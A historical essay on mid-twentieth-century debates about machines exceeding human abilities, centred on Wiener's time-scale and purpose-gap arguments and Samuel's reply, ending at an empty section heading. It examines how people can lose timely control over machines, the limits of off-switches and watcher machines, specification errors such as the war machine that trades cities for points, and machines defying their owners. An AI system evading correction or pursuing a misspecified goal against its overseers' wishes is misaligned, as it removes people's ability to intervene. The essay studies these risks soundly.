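# Early Arguments about Machines That Exceed Human Capacity, and Why Their Consequences Are Hard to Foresee

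## What was being asked, and where the question came from

Between the 1940s and the 1970s, the founders of computing, cybernetics and artificial intelligence argued over whether machines could come to do more than their makers, and whether anyone could foresee the consequences. The argument began almost as soon as electronic computers existed. Much of it concerned older ideas. Ada Lovelace, in *Notes by the Translator* (1843), had denied that a calculating engine could originate anything, and Samuel Butler, in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), had predicted that machines would one day rule the earth.

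Four people were central to the twentieth-century arguments. Alan Turing, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, expected machines to surpass human abilities. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), feared that machines would act faster than people could understand and correct them. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM who wrote a checkers program that improved with play, replied to Wiener that a machine only carries out the intentions of the people who program and use it. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German ciphers, expected machines to design better machines and coined the term "intelligence explosion" for the result.

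### Exceeding people, and foreseeing the results

Early writers often conflated the question of whether machines can exceed people with the question of whether anyone can foresee the results. An adding machine outdoes any clerk at arithmetic, yet its behavior is easy to predict. A machine can also perform only moderately well and still behave in ways its builders don't understand. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) allows for such a machine, which works although its engineers cannot properly describe how, because they developed it largely by experiment.

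"Exceed" can mean two very different things. One is task superiority, which means doing a particular task better, faster or more accurately than people do. Arithmetic is the standard example. Turing used it in a sample exchange for his imitation game, a test in which an interrogator puts typed questions to hidden respondents. Turing had the respondent take about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and get the answer wrong by a hundred. He remarked that a man who tried to pass for a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic.

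General superiority means surpassing people across all or nearly all intellectual activities. A machine could beat people at a hundred separate tasks and still fall well short of this. No machine of the period came close, so the example has to be imaginary. Good supplied one in 1959, in a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) reprints. In it, people put a sufficiently capable machine to work designing a better one, the process runs away, and machines take over every problem of science and technology.

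"Foresee" can also mean two things here, predicting what a machine will do or predicting how it will affect society. The Jacquard loom, for example, weaves patterns under the control of punched cards. Anyone who can read the cards can predict which threads the loom will lift next, but can't learn from them what will happen to weavers' wages. Someone who correctly believes that a machine does only what its cards specify may therefore still be wrong to find this reassuring.

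### Computers and programs that learn

Turing explained the digital computer by comparing it with a human computer, a clerk who follows fixed rules from a book and calculates on paper. The machine has three parts: a store, which corresponds to the paper; an executive unit, which carries out individual operations such as multiplication; and a control, which ensures that the machine follows its instructions correctly and in order. The store also holds the book of rules, written as numbers. Turing's example instruction, 6809430217, means add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. The final 17 specifies the operation. Other instructions send the control to a different place in the list, either always or only if some position contains zero, so the machine can repeat the same few steps until a condition is met.

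A stored-program computer holds its instructions in the same store as its data. An operator can give it a new job by changing the contents of the store, without altering the machinery. Given enough storage and speed, such a machine can do the work of any other digital computer.

Turing pointed out that a digital computer moves from one definite state to another, so anyone who knew its present state and inputs could in principle work out every later state. By his count, the computer running at Manchester had about 10 to the power of 50,000 possible states. He saw no reason why a second computer could not do the predicting if it was fast enough and had enough storage, but that does not mean a person could.

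Programs also differ in whether they learn. A fixed program responds to the same situation in the same way however often it has failed before, while a learning program changes its later behaviour based on results, such as games won and lost. A program for a board game, for example, might judge a position by counting several features (pieces ahead, freedom to move) and multiplying each count by a stored number. When the results are bad, another part of the program alters those numbers. The programmer wrote the rule for altering them but not the numbers the machine ends up with, and after a thousand games would have to look them up.

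People imagined learning machines well before there were computers. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines, describes a paper written in about 1867 by the young Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist. Marshall imagined a device full of wheels. Whenever two wheels turned together, the device linked them with a loose band, and each repetition tightened the band until turning one wheel also turned the other. He then extended the device so that it could learn from the good and bad results of its own actions. Marshall read the paper to a discussion club in Cambridge, but it did not appear in the scientific literature until 1994, so it is very unlikely to have influenced Turing's generation.

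### Lovelace on the Analytical Engine

Lovelace did influence these early arguments. Charles Babbage, a Cambridge mathematician, had planned two machines. The Difference Engine could only add, and produced tables by repeated addition. The Analytical Engine was to take its instructions from punched cards, as the Jacquard loom did, and carry out any sequence of operations they specified. Babbage never completed it. He lectured on it in Turin in 1840, and the military engineer Luigi Menabrea published an account in French in 1842. Lovelace translated the account and added long Notes of her own, working closely with Babbage.

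Lovelace's famous sentences open her last Note, where she wanted to prevent exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", and that it can follow a mathematical analysis but cannot anticipate a mathematical truth. Later writers extended her remark about one unbuilt engine to all machines, claiming that a machine originates nothing and does only what we know how to order it to do. Turing disputed this claim, known as the Lovelace objection, in 1950.

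Quoted alone, those sentences make her seem more dismissive than she was. She had no doubt that the engine could outperform people at some tasks. She thought it could settle things that human brains find it "difficult or impossible to work out unerringly", such as the motion of the moon. Several astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients for that motion. They disagreed on the sign of fourteen and agreed exactly on only 101 of the others. Most errors of this kind came from slips in the working, which the engine would eliminate. She also thought that it might act on things other than numbers, and might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical notes in a suitable form.

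Lovelace stressed that the engine can solve a formula that nobody has worked out, as long as someone knows the series of operations. A person can therefore know what they have ordered without knowing what will come out. She also noted that the cards may give the engine wrong orders, and that several sets of effects go on in it at once and influence one another. Tracing them all correctly, she thought, is as hard as tracing the relations among social statistics. She also guessed at an effect beyond the machine, which she called "somewhat speculative": the labour of putting mathematics into a form the engine could use would change mathematics itself. All this is consistent with her claim that the engine originates nothing, so that claim, even if true, leaves open whether people can foresee the engine's consequences.

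### Butler's machines

Butler came at the subject from natural history. He was a Cambridge graduate running sheep in New Zealand when he got hold of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and in June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper printed his letter over the signature Cellarius. The argument in The Press goes like this:

1. Machines have advanced from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, far faster than plants and animals ever changed.
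2. Something like selection drives the advance. Usefulness to man does for machines what natural selection does for living things, and the pocket watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century.
3. People keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves and act by themselves. This power will be to machines what intellect has been to the human race.
4. In the course of ages, then, people will become the inferior race, and will stand to machines as the horse and the dog stand to man.
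5. Machines will treat people kindly, because they need people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring.
6. The need may not last. Machines already help to make machines, and human interest lies in taking this further.

Butler concluded from this that people should destroy every machine at once. If they could not, he argued, that proved their servitude had already begun.

The problem is in the second step, because selection for service ought to produce better servants. Farmers have bred cattle for usefulness for thousands of years, and the cattle are no closer to controlling the farm. Butler began to answer this in the letter itself, where he observed that every day more men were spending their lives tending machines. He took the idea further in his satirical novel *Erewhon or, Over the Range* (1872), whose narrator translates a treatise from a country that has destroyed its advanced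 machinery. In the treatise, as *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts, people and machines evolve together under the pressure of the market. People put labour and money into better machines because they believe it is in their interest, and they become more dependent on machines without anybody having chosen it. This argument is better than the analogy with species, and it does not require machines to be clever or to want to dominate.

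The treatise, *The Book of the Machines*, also discusses foresight, which the letter had hardly touched. It argues that an observer who knew no science and saw the earth when it was a hot cinder would surely have said that nothing conscious could ever come of it. Yet consciousness did arise, and another kind of mind may follow, one "so foreign to man that his experience can give him no help" in conceiving it. The treatise's author fears no existing machine, only how quickly machines are turning into something else. He wants people to check their progress while they still can, even if that means destroying machines he admits are harmless. The cinder example is a good reply to anyone who calls mechanical minds impossible because there is no sign of them yet, but it gives no reason to think them likely.

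By his own account, Butler did not mean any of this seriously. In a letter to Darwin, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he called the theory "obviously absurd" and said that he had first worked it out "for mere fun". He had put it into the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible, and his target was a work of theology, Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* of 1736. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, dated that June, he likewise presents the chapters as an example of the "specious misuse of analogy". The disclaimer to Darwin calls for some caution, since Butler admired him and was afraid of having seemed to mock him. Butler also kept returning to the idea. He rewrote the 1863 letter for a London paper in 1865 and again for the novel, and in another piece of 1865 he argued nearly the reverse, that machines are extra limbs which have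 made human beings what they are. He seems to have been trying out a thought from several sides rather than making a prophecy. lukeprog puts the 1863 letter at the head of a timeline of warnings about machine intelligence without mentioning the disclaimer, which makes Butler seem more earnest than he said he was. The argument is no better or worse for having started as a joke, and Turing, for one, brought up *Erewhon* in 1951 when he spoke of machines taking control.

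### "Giant brains"

When the University of Pennsylvania unveiled ENIAC, its room-sized electronic calculator, in February 1946, reporters called it a "giant brain" or an "electronic brain", and people used these names for later machines too. Edmund Berkeley, who had come to computing from the insurance business, titled his popular 1949 book *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*.

Many of the people who built and used the early computers were quick to reject the phrase "electronic brain". In Britain the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had been to Philadelphia to use ENIAC, wrote to *The Times* in November 1946 to object that the phrase implied powers the machines did not have. Sir Charles Darwin, grandson of the naturalist and director of the laboratory where Turing was then designing a computer, wrote to the same paper to say that the new machines would not replace thought. Hartree later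 quoted Lovelace's sentence in a book, but added that it did not rule out a machine that could think for itself. Most denials did not include this qualification. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation was still surveying such attitudes in 1963.

Some of the talk comparing computers to brains deserved skepticism. People made much of the fact that computers and nerves are both electrical. Turing called the importance they gave this a superstition, because Babbage's engine would have used only wheels and cards and could in principle have done the same work. But the builders' reassurance again confused the two questions. Even if a machine does not think, the people in charge of it may not know what they have told it to do.

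## Wiener's case that machines outrun the understanding of their makers

Norbert Wiener argued against the usual reassurance about computers in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. The paper appeared in *Science* on 6 May 1960 and grew out of a lecture he gave in Chicago on 27 December 1959. He began with a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. People took this to mean that they could always interfere with a machine and change what it was doing, so they dismissed Butler's prediction that machines would take control.

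These are really two beliefs. A machine could be completely unoriginal and still do its damage before anyone could interfere. Wiener rejected both, but his case for danger rests mostly on the question of interference. He did not number his steps, but they run roughly like this:

1. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act much faster and more precisely than people. They can therefore have task superiority without being more intelligent than anyone.
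2. People can perhaps understand any machine they build sooner or later, but they may not understand what it is doing until after it has finished.
3. To prevent a disaster, people need some way of changing the machine's course. They also need information, in time, that they ought to use it.
4. So people may have the power to stop a machine and still fail to stop it before the harm is done.
5. A machine works toward the goal written into it, which may differ from what its owners want.
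6. When nobody can interfere in time, nobody corrects the difference.
7. So a machine no more intelligent than its makers can bring about a disaster that none of them wanted. Anyone who starts a machine without being able to interfere with it should be sure beforehand that its goal is the right one.

Steps 1 to 4 are the time-scale argument. Step 5 describes the purpose gap, the difference between the goal written into a machine and what its owners want.

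Wiener's argument starts from the premise that machines may "transcend man in the performance of tasks" without surpassing human intelligence at all, as an adding machine shows. He thought the human brain was still far better than any machine at the higher levels of reasoning. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview published by U.S. News & World Report on 24 February 1964, he said that machines would not learn more than people "for a long time, if ever". Someone who is certain that no machine will ever match a human mind therefore has no reason yet to reject his argument.

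### Understanding that comes too late

Wiener argued that people may come to understand a machine they built too late to change what it does. He granted that perhaps people cannot, in principle, make a machine whose behavior they will never comprehend. But they might need much longer to comprehend it than the machine needs to run, and he would not promise that they would manage it within any fixed number of years or even generations. Someone who works out in March what a machine was doing in January can apply that knowledge to the next machine, but can no longer change what happened in January. Wiener's own example was a driver who sees a wall and reaches for the brake too late, which can happen even to someone who understands cars perfectly well.

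Wiener concluded that our understanding of machines should develop as fast as their performance. This standard seems too strict for most machines. People can stop an elevator without knowing how its motor works, and a driver only needs to know that there is a wall ahead. They need to learn early enough that something is going wrong, and they can often do so without knowing the cause.

Wiener's comparison with ataxia fits this weaker requirement better. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but he no longer receives signals from his muscles and tendons about his position. He can't stand up because he can't tell when he is about to fall. A paralyzed man, by contrast, may know exactly how he is lying but be unable to move. An off switch protects people against the equivalent of paralysis but not of ataxia, because the person standing next to the switch may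 not learn until too late that it was time to press it.

The journalist Doug Hill, in *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (2017), takes speed to be Wiener's most basic reason for expecting people to lose control. The driver and the wall reminded Hill of the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American stock averages fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes, a drop later blamed on computerized trading programs. The comparison is apt because the programs had only task superiority, yet people had just minutes to find out what was happening. Hill also mentions the Deepwater Horizon well, which was still leaking oil into the Gulf of Mexico at the time. That case was closer to paralysis, because people knew about the leak but weren't sure how to stop it.

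One answer to the time-scale argument is to build a second machine, as fast as the first, that watches it and shuts it down. Wiener considered a version of this in his last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), where he discussed the "fail-safe" devices that engineers had become enthusiastic about. These devices direct a failure into a harmless form. A pump that is about to break down, for example, should empty itself rather than explode. Wiener thought such devices were legitimate and useful against a danger people already understood, but nearly worthless against one nobody had recognized.

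This is a good reply, and it restores part of his strict standard, because someone has to understand the machine well enough to know what to guard against. But whoever designs the watching machine has to decide which outcomes count as failures, and can leave one out as easily as the original machine's designer could, however fast the watching machine is.

### The purpose gap

Nuclear war was the example that worried Wiener most. He thought armed forces might well use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change in the meantime. Designers would have to use war games instead, and someone would have to write the rules for winning. If the rules awarded points for destroying enemy bases and took none away for losing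 cities at home, a machine that learned to score well would learn to give up the cities. Wiener called this "a nominal victory on points", which would sacrifice everything the country cared about, including its survival. In *God and Golem* he added that the machine will give survival no weight unless someone has explicitly included it in the definition of victory.

The war machine can fail its makers while working properly and following its instructions. Wiener thought that folk tales about magic had described this kind of failure long before engineers encountered it, because the magic in them grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a talisman for £200. Shortly afterward, a man from his son's factory tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is offering £200 in consolation. The father had not said that he wanted his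 son to stay alive, because that was too obvious to mention.

In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" a boy orders a broom to fetch water, cannot stop it, and almost drowns before his master comes home. Wiener treated this too as a tale of literal-minded magic, but it illustrates the time-scale argument as well. The boy can see that there is too much water, but Wiener remarked that if he had to search his master's library for the right spell, he might drown before he found it. Another of Wiener's examples, the fisherman who frees a genie from a jar in the *Arabian Nights*, does not really belong with the others, because that genie has vowed to kill the man who frees him and careful wording does not protect against malice.

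In *God and Golem* Wiener explained why it is hard for designers to close the purpose gap by writing down what they want. A machine can learn a task only if there is a clear, objective test of success. Chess has one, because players may argue about how to win but not about who has won. He put the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland* at the other extreme. Nobody can learn to win it, because the Queen keeps changing the rules and winning has no fixed meaning. War and business are in between. To make a machine learn them, someone must replace a vague aim with a precise one, and the precise one may be wrong.

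People with vague aims usually get by because they can look at the early results, dislike them, and change course. Wiener pointed out that they lose this chance when the feedback runs inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has reached its goal. They then have to foresee every step in advance, when they are used to looking a little way ahead and dealing with difficulties as they come up. He thought human weakness had so far protected people from much of their own folly, because they had lacked the means to carry out a badly chosen purpose thoroughly.

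### The bottle factory in numbers

In Wiener's simplest example, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. The factory fills his stores with bottles he can't sell, and he goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Wiener gave no figures, so the ones below are invented and count six months as 180 days.

| Bottles made per day | Bottles sold per day | Delay before the owner finds out | Unsold bottles |
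|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 60,000 | 7 days | 280,000 |
| 100,000 | 60,000 | 180 days | 7,200,000 |
| 200,000 | 60,000 | 180 days | 25,200,000 |
| 60,000 | 60,000 | 180 days | 0 |

The unsold stock is the daily surplus multiplied by the delay. With a surplus of 40,000 bottles a day and a delay of 180 days, the owner has 7.2 million unsold bottles, or four months of sales. If each bottle cost five cents to make, he has spent $360,000 on them. Doubling the factory's speed makes the stock three and a half times as large, because every extra bottle goes unsold.

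The loss is the product of the purpose gap and the delay, so it disappears if either is zero. A factory whose program matches output to sales does no harm however long the owner stays away, and a badly programmed factory does little harm if he finds out within a day.

The factory is not a very good illustration of machines that are too fast for people, though. Six months is a long time by human standards, and the owner could have checked his warehouse at any point. His case is one of ataxia, which a monthly stock count would have remedied.

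### Machines that revise their own policies

A learning machine is harder to keep track of than the bottle factory. Wiener explained why using the philosopher Bertrand Russell's hierarchy of logical types, in which classes of things sit below classes of classes, and so on. He saw a similar hierarchy in chess. A player chooses the next moves and, at a higher level, a strategy. The next level up is weighing the general considerations that favor one strategy over another, and the level above that is judging how much past games still count, since they become less relevant as chess theory develops. Each level requires the player to study a longer record than the one below it.

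Machines can also operate at different levels. A fixed program operates at the lowest. A learning program operates one level higher, because it stops playing from time to time and uses its record of past games to revise the numbers by which it scores moves. Wiener saw no definite limit to how high a level engineers could reach, although he expected the brain to remain better at some level for a long time. But he thought it futile to look for a policy that would be best at every level at once, and compared the attempt to Russell's puzzle about a barber who shaves exactly those people who do not shave themselves.

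In *God and Golem*, Wiener gave the example of a machine that might weigh command of the board, mobility and number of pieces in the ratio 9:4:4, which learning might change to 10:3:2. Suppose it must choose between two moves with invented scores. Move A scores 2 for command, 5 for mobility and 4 for pieces, while move B scores 4, 2 and 2. Under the old weights A totals 54 and B totals 52, so the machine plays A. Under the new weights A totals 43 and B totals 50, so it plays B. A programmer who relies on the old weights will now predict the wrong move. He can predict the right one by reading out the new weights and calculating the totals, provided he finishes before the machine plays.

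Wiener concluded that with this kind of programming, designers and operators no longer effectively understand many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. His evidence was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. This supports the time-scale argument, because people who no longer know a machine's current policy need more time to work out what it is doing.

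Wiener also made a more ambitious argument, comparing intelligent machines to slaves. Slavery is cruel, he wrote, but it is also self-contradictory, because a master wants his slave to be both intelligent enough to help him and subservient, and he can't fully have both. He suggested that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. As machines operate at a higher and higher psychological level, he thought, the catastrophe that Butler had foreseen comes nearer.

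Wiener's analogy with the Greek slave has very little argument behind it. The slave had his own wishes before he was enslaved, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would have any. A better version of the argument doesn't depend on such wishes. A really intelligent assistant will sometimes see that an order defeats its own purpose. It must then either depart from the order, and so not be fully subservient, or carry out an order it knows to be bad, and so waste its intelligence. Even this version applies only to machines far more intelligent than any that existed in 1960, so the reader must accept much more than the time-scale argument requires.

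The paper ends with science, a case in which people are the faster side. Wiener expected trouble whenever two controllers worked together at very different speeds, whichever was faster, and he considered science a very slow controller. Fifty years in the development of science, he wrote, are like a day in the life of an individual. A scientist may believe that the whole enterprise serves human ends, but he sees only a small part of it and can't wait long enough to see the results. Wiener therefore rejected the "naive assumption" that it is always better to put new powers to use as fast as possible. The difficulty is the same as with machines, because the person who has to act does not yet have the information he needs to decide whether to go on.

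### From the 1949 essay to *God and Golem*

Wiener had been thinking about the purpose gap for more than ten years before the *Science* paper. In 1949 *The New York Times* invited him to describe what the machine age would ultimately be like. He wrote a draft, which the Sunday editor disliked, and then wrote another. The newspaper asked him to resend the first draft to combine the two, but he was traveling in Mexico and gave up on the project. Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, came across the essay in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology archives in December 2012, and John Markoff published excerpts in the *Times* the following year.

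*The Machine Age* (1949) describes a factory almost without employees, in which a computer reads gauges and thermometers, opens valves, and checks the results. The machine could learn if its performance were allowed to alter its program. Wiener warned that if employers went on valuing workers only for their output, such factories would bring "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". He also wrote that machines will carry out the request people actually make, even when they should have made a different one, and he was already using "The Monkey's Paw" as his example. In Markoff's excerpts, he mentions that electronic computers are fast but bases no warning on it.

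In the essay, Wiener also warned that every degree of independence people give a learning machine is a degree of possible defiance. This warning fits awkwardly with the purpose gap, where the danger is that a machine does exactly what people ask. Wiener never quite separated the two fears, and the slave paradox of 1960 continues the fear of defiance.

Both concerns appear in Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), his popular book on cybernetics and society. He compared a machine that learns and makes decisions to a djinnee, and warned that nothing would oblige it to decide as people would have done. Steven Pinker identifies this with what is now called the value-alignment problem, or how to get a machine's goals to match human ones. That is a fair description of the purpose gap, but the djinnee also has a will of its own, so the passage warns about defiance as well.

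By 1964 Wiener was putting more of the blame on people. He told U.S. News & World Report that the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness". He said people were using computers intelligently in about 10 percent of cases, and in many of the others they were trying to buy intelligence they did not have. If people turned out to be less smart than their machines, he said, that would be suicide, not murder. He also returned to his factory example, this time with automation that can easily produce more than the whole market will consume.

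*God and Golem* describes people whom Wiener called gadget worshipers. They admire machines for their speed and accuracy, and they like a subordinate that never talks back. Wiener suspected that they also wanted to escape responsibility for terrible decisions by leaving those decisions to a device that seemed objective. He compared them to shipwrecked sailors who draw lots to decide whom to eat, and to armies that give some members of a firing squad blanks. The ataxia comparison does not cover this kind of failure, in which the operator has a working switch and all the information he needs but still prefers to let the machine decide.

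### What Wiener advised

Wiener did not want to abolish computers, and he did not think anyone could. Once people know how to build them, he told U.S. News & World Report, they can't get rid of the knowledge, any more than Adam and Eve could. But they could still decline to use a machine in a particular case, just as they need not use a new weapon as soon as they have made it. According to Hill, Wiener himself refused to take part in military and corporate projects that he thought would make the dangers worse, and this harmed his career considerably.

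Where people did use machines, Wiener wanted them to stay involved while the machines worked. He said he would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over. His most detailed example in *God and Golem* is translation. There is no set of rules for judging whether a translation is good. A second machine could translate a Danish text back into English for comparison with the original, but a poor translation might still pass this test. Wiener therefore proposed that an expert translator teach the machine and criticize its work. The machine could offer several versions of each sentence for the expert to choose from, so he would not have to wait for a finished text. Wiener wanted doctors to use diagnostic machines in the same way, and expected many deaths if the machines ever completed the diagnosis alone.

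He suggested a different use of computers for decisions about nuclear war. He told U.S. News & World Report that people needed a system that would show them what would happen if they pushed the button under many different circumstances, and tell them when not to push it, rather than one that told them when to push it.

These proposals are sensible, and they address both halves of his argument, because a human critic can notice a wrong purpose that nobody had managed to write down. They work best when the task isn't urgent. A translator who checks every sentence works more slowly than the machine would alone but faster than he would without it, and Wiener was content with that. An army that believes it has minutes to respond to an attack will be much less willing to slow down, so human checking is hardest to maintain in the case that frightened Wiener most.

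### Which premises carry the conclusion

Wiener's conclusion does not depend on much of what he said about machines, including the slave paradox and the claim that machines show originality. The bottle factory doesn't learn anything or surprise anyone with its methods. It follows a fixed instruction exactly, and the owner is ruined. One could accept the Lovelace objection in full and still agree that machines are dangerous in the way Wiener described. Learning makes the danger worse because it takes away information that the designers used to have.

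The argument depends mainly on two conditions, a gap between the machine's purpose and its makers' purpose and a lack of timely correction. Both vary from case to case, and nothing in the argument shows that they will usually occur together. Wiener seems to have thought they would. He wrote that "disastrous results are to be expected" wherever two agencies foreign to each other work toward a common purpose, but his reason was that the results will be unsatisfactory if the two communicate incompletely about that purpose. Many unsatisfactory results are not disasters, such as a poor translation when the reader can ask for another one.

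Whether an unsatisfactory result becomes a disaster depends on how much the machine controls and whether anyone can undo what it has done. Wiener touched on this when he described an action as "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene. Irrevocability matters at least as much as speed here. If people can reverse a fast machine's mistakes, they have time to understand it afterward, which is all that Wiener promised them in his concession about comprehension.

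Wiener's main advice, to be quite sure of the purpose before starting a machine, is harder to follow than he made it sound. By his own account, people discover much of what they want by seeing early results and disliking them, so they can't be quite sure beforehand. The safer lesson from his premises is that nobody should start a machine they can't interrupt when its mistakes would be irreversible. He came close to saying this in 1964, when he called programming nuclear war by artificial criteria of success "top-level foolishness".

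## Samuel's case that a machine only carries out human intentions

Arthur Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960, a little over four months after Wiener's paper appeared there. Samuel accepted that machines could outdo people at particular tasks, since his own checkers program could beat him, but he did not think this was a reason to fear them. Burck (1964) reported in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for *Fortune*, that by 1964 the program beat Samuel consistently.

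### No will of its own

Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the main part of the reply. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic, and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in".

Samuel argued that a machine's apparent intentions all come from its programmer. Some, he wrote, are the programmer's own intentions, specified in advance. The rest are "subsidiary intentions", which the machine derives from these by following rules that the programmer also supplied. In checkers, for example, the programmer supplies the aim of winning. The program may then seem to want to lure an opponent's piece into a trap, but only because it has calculated that the trap leads toward a win.

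Samuel concluded that a machine can't do anything until someone has told it how to proceed. He wrote that anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and that people act as mechanically as machines do.

Some researchers were willing to accept something like the second belief. Burck reports that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology argued that a person is no more or less determinate than a computer. In their view, genes program people at birth, and everything afterward depends on how they absorb and use their experiences.

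The choice Samuel offers also leaves out a third possibility, compatibilism, which many philosophers hold. It says that human will is real even though human actions have causes. If it is right, people can have intentions of their own even though they got them from parents and teachers, and a machine's aims could likewise be its own even though they came from somewhere else. Samuel therefore needs some further difference between programming and upbringing. The obvious one is that a programmer writes down the aim and the rules, which no parent can do. That difference is real, but it would not apply to a machine whose aims nobody had written down.

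Even if Samuel was right about will, he answered only part of Wiener's case. He had a good reply to the comparison with the Greek slave and to the warnings about defiance, but not to the examples of the bottle factory and the war machine, which cause disasters without having any wishes.

Subsidiary intentions even help explain how the war machine gives up cities at home. Samuel could correctly say that the machine derived this aim from the programmer's aim by following the programmer's rules, but nobody in the army intended to lose the cities. Samuel treated what programmers specify as what they intend, so his argument cannot account for the purpose gap.

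Wiener had once made much the same point about will as Samuel. In an earlier paper, on which Samuel (1981) later commented, Wiener wrote that machines threaten people with "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not with an independent will. The two men could still disagree about how dangerous those shortcomings would become once a fast machine was acting on them.

The psychologist Ulric Neisser thought that machines were dangerous partly because they lacked human motives. If machines really thought as people do, he told Burck's readers, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. People pursue many aims at once, and others expect them to do the right thing even in circumstances nobody foresaw, whereas a computer works only on the problem it has been given and copes only with situations its programmer anticipated. An officer ordered to trade his own cities for points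 would probably object, but a machine with no will of its own would carry out the order.

### Causes, foresight and responsibility

Samuel's remark that nothing comes out which has not been put in could mean any of the following:

- **The causal claim:** everything a machine does results from what people and circumstances have put into it.
- **The foresight claim:** the people who put these things in can tell what will come out.
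- **The responsibility claim:** people, and not the machine, must answer for what it does.

The causal claim is true of a working computer, but only if "put in" has a very broad meaning. Samuel had not himself put in the judgments that his checkers program reached by learning, so he has to count the program's experience, and everything that follows from applying the rules to it, as put in. Even a result that astonished everyone who had worked on the program would then count as put in.

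The foresight claim therefore doesn't follow from the causal one. The rules of checkers fit on a page and fully determine which moves are legal, but Burck put the number of possible choices in a game at 10 to the power of 40, too many for even the fastest computer of the time to run through. An article in *Creative Computing* (1977) accepted that any computer that thinks or learns does so because of its program, but rejected the ideas that a computer can be no more intelligent than its programmer and that the programmer can accurately predict its behavior.

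The responsibility claim can be true even where the foresight claim is false. Someone who lights a bonfire in a dry wood and expects only a bonfire is still to blame for the forest fire, because he should have known that he couldn't predict how far it would spread. Similarly, an army that starts a machine it doesn't understand is responsible for starting it, whatever the machine then does.

To deny that machines have wills, Samuel needs the causal claim and some reason why a derived aim does not belong to the machine. To say that people should blame themselves for what their machines do, he needs the responsibility claim, and Wiener agreed that they should. But to show that machines aren't dangerous in the way Wiener described, Samuel needs the foresight claim, or at least the weaker claim that people will find out in time to intervene. He argues for neither in the passage about magic and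 will.

### Whether understanding keeps up

Samuel also argued that people would keep up with their machines, and this argument is better than the one about will. According to Burck, Samuel liked to say that the limitations of the computer are in man and not in the machine. He thought that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding, than the machine will simulate, so people who want machines that appear smarter than themselves must first become smarter than the machines.

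Samuel held this view even though he expected computers to do a great deal. He predicted that programs would tell machines how to modify their own rules, and how to modify the way they modified them. Machines would program other machines, and might even design and build more powerful ones. But he insisted that a machine could do none of this until someone had shown it how, and that people would first have to understand more than they did at the time.

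This directly contradicts Wiener, who feared that performance would get ahead of understanding. It was also a reasonable belief about programs that people wrote by hand. Burck notes that ordinary programs contained thousands of instructions, and that a researcher had to spell out in minute detail how the machine was to do anything original.

A person can understand how a machine works without understanding what it is doing at a given moment. Samuel knew the methods of his checkers program as well as anyone could. He explained that it beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it make in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. He meant this to show that the machine had no mysterious insight, but it also means that no one could repeat the analysis before the machine moved. His explanation is therefore an excellent example of Wiener's time-scale argument. Being unable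 to follow the machine in time does no harm in checkers, where the programmer can lose the game and study it afterward.

His argument has a similar weakness when one machine designs another. Someone has to understand the design method to start the process, but they don't have to understand everything the method produces. A teacher who explains algebra to a gifted pupil may not understand the theorems the pupil later proves.

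Samuel admitted one apparent exception, which was that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of them. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described two approaches researchers were then taking. Some wanted to fully understand intellectual processes such as planning and learning. Others studied random nets, artificial networks meant to duplicate what their designers assumed the brain does. The best known of these was Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, which learned to recognize letters and numbers by strengthening connections that had led to successful responses.

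Samuel thought that nobody knew enough about the brain's connections to make a reasonable copy. He guessed that success was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added an estimate by others that the parts alone would cost more than $1 quintillion, at five cents per brain cell and one cent per connection. The arithmetic is badly wrong, because Burck says the brain has 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which would cost about $10.5 billion. Even with 10,000 connections per cell, the total would be about $1 trillion, a millionth of the published figure.

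A network that strengthens its own connections spares its builders from working out the correct connections themselves, and this reason for trying it matters more than the cost. Samuel replied that people would improve their chances of building an artificial brain only as they understood thinking better, and that their control over it would grow with their understanding. He had good reason to say this about hand-written programs, but much less reason to say it about networks that learn. The neural networks behind today's language models descend from those learning networks, so his argument least fits the kind of machine that is now usual.

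### IBM's reassurance

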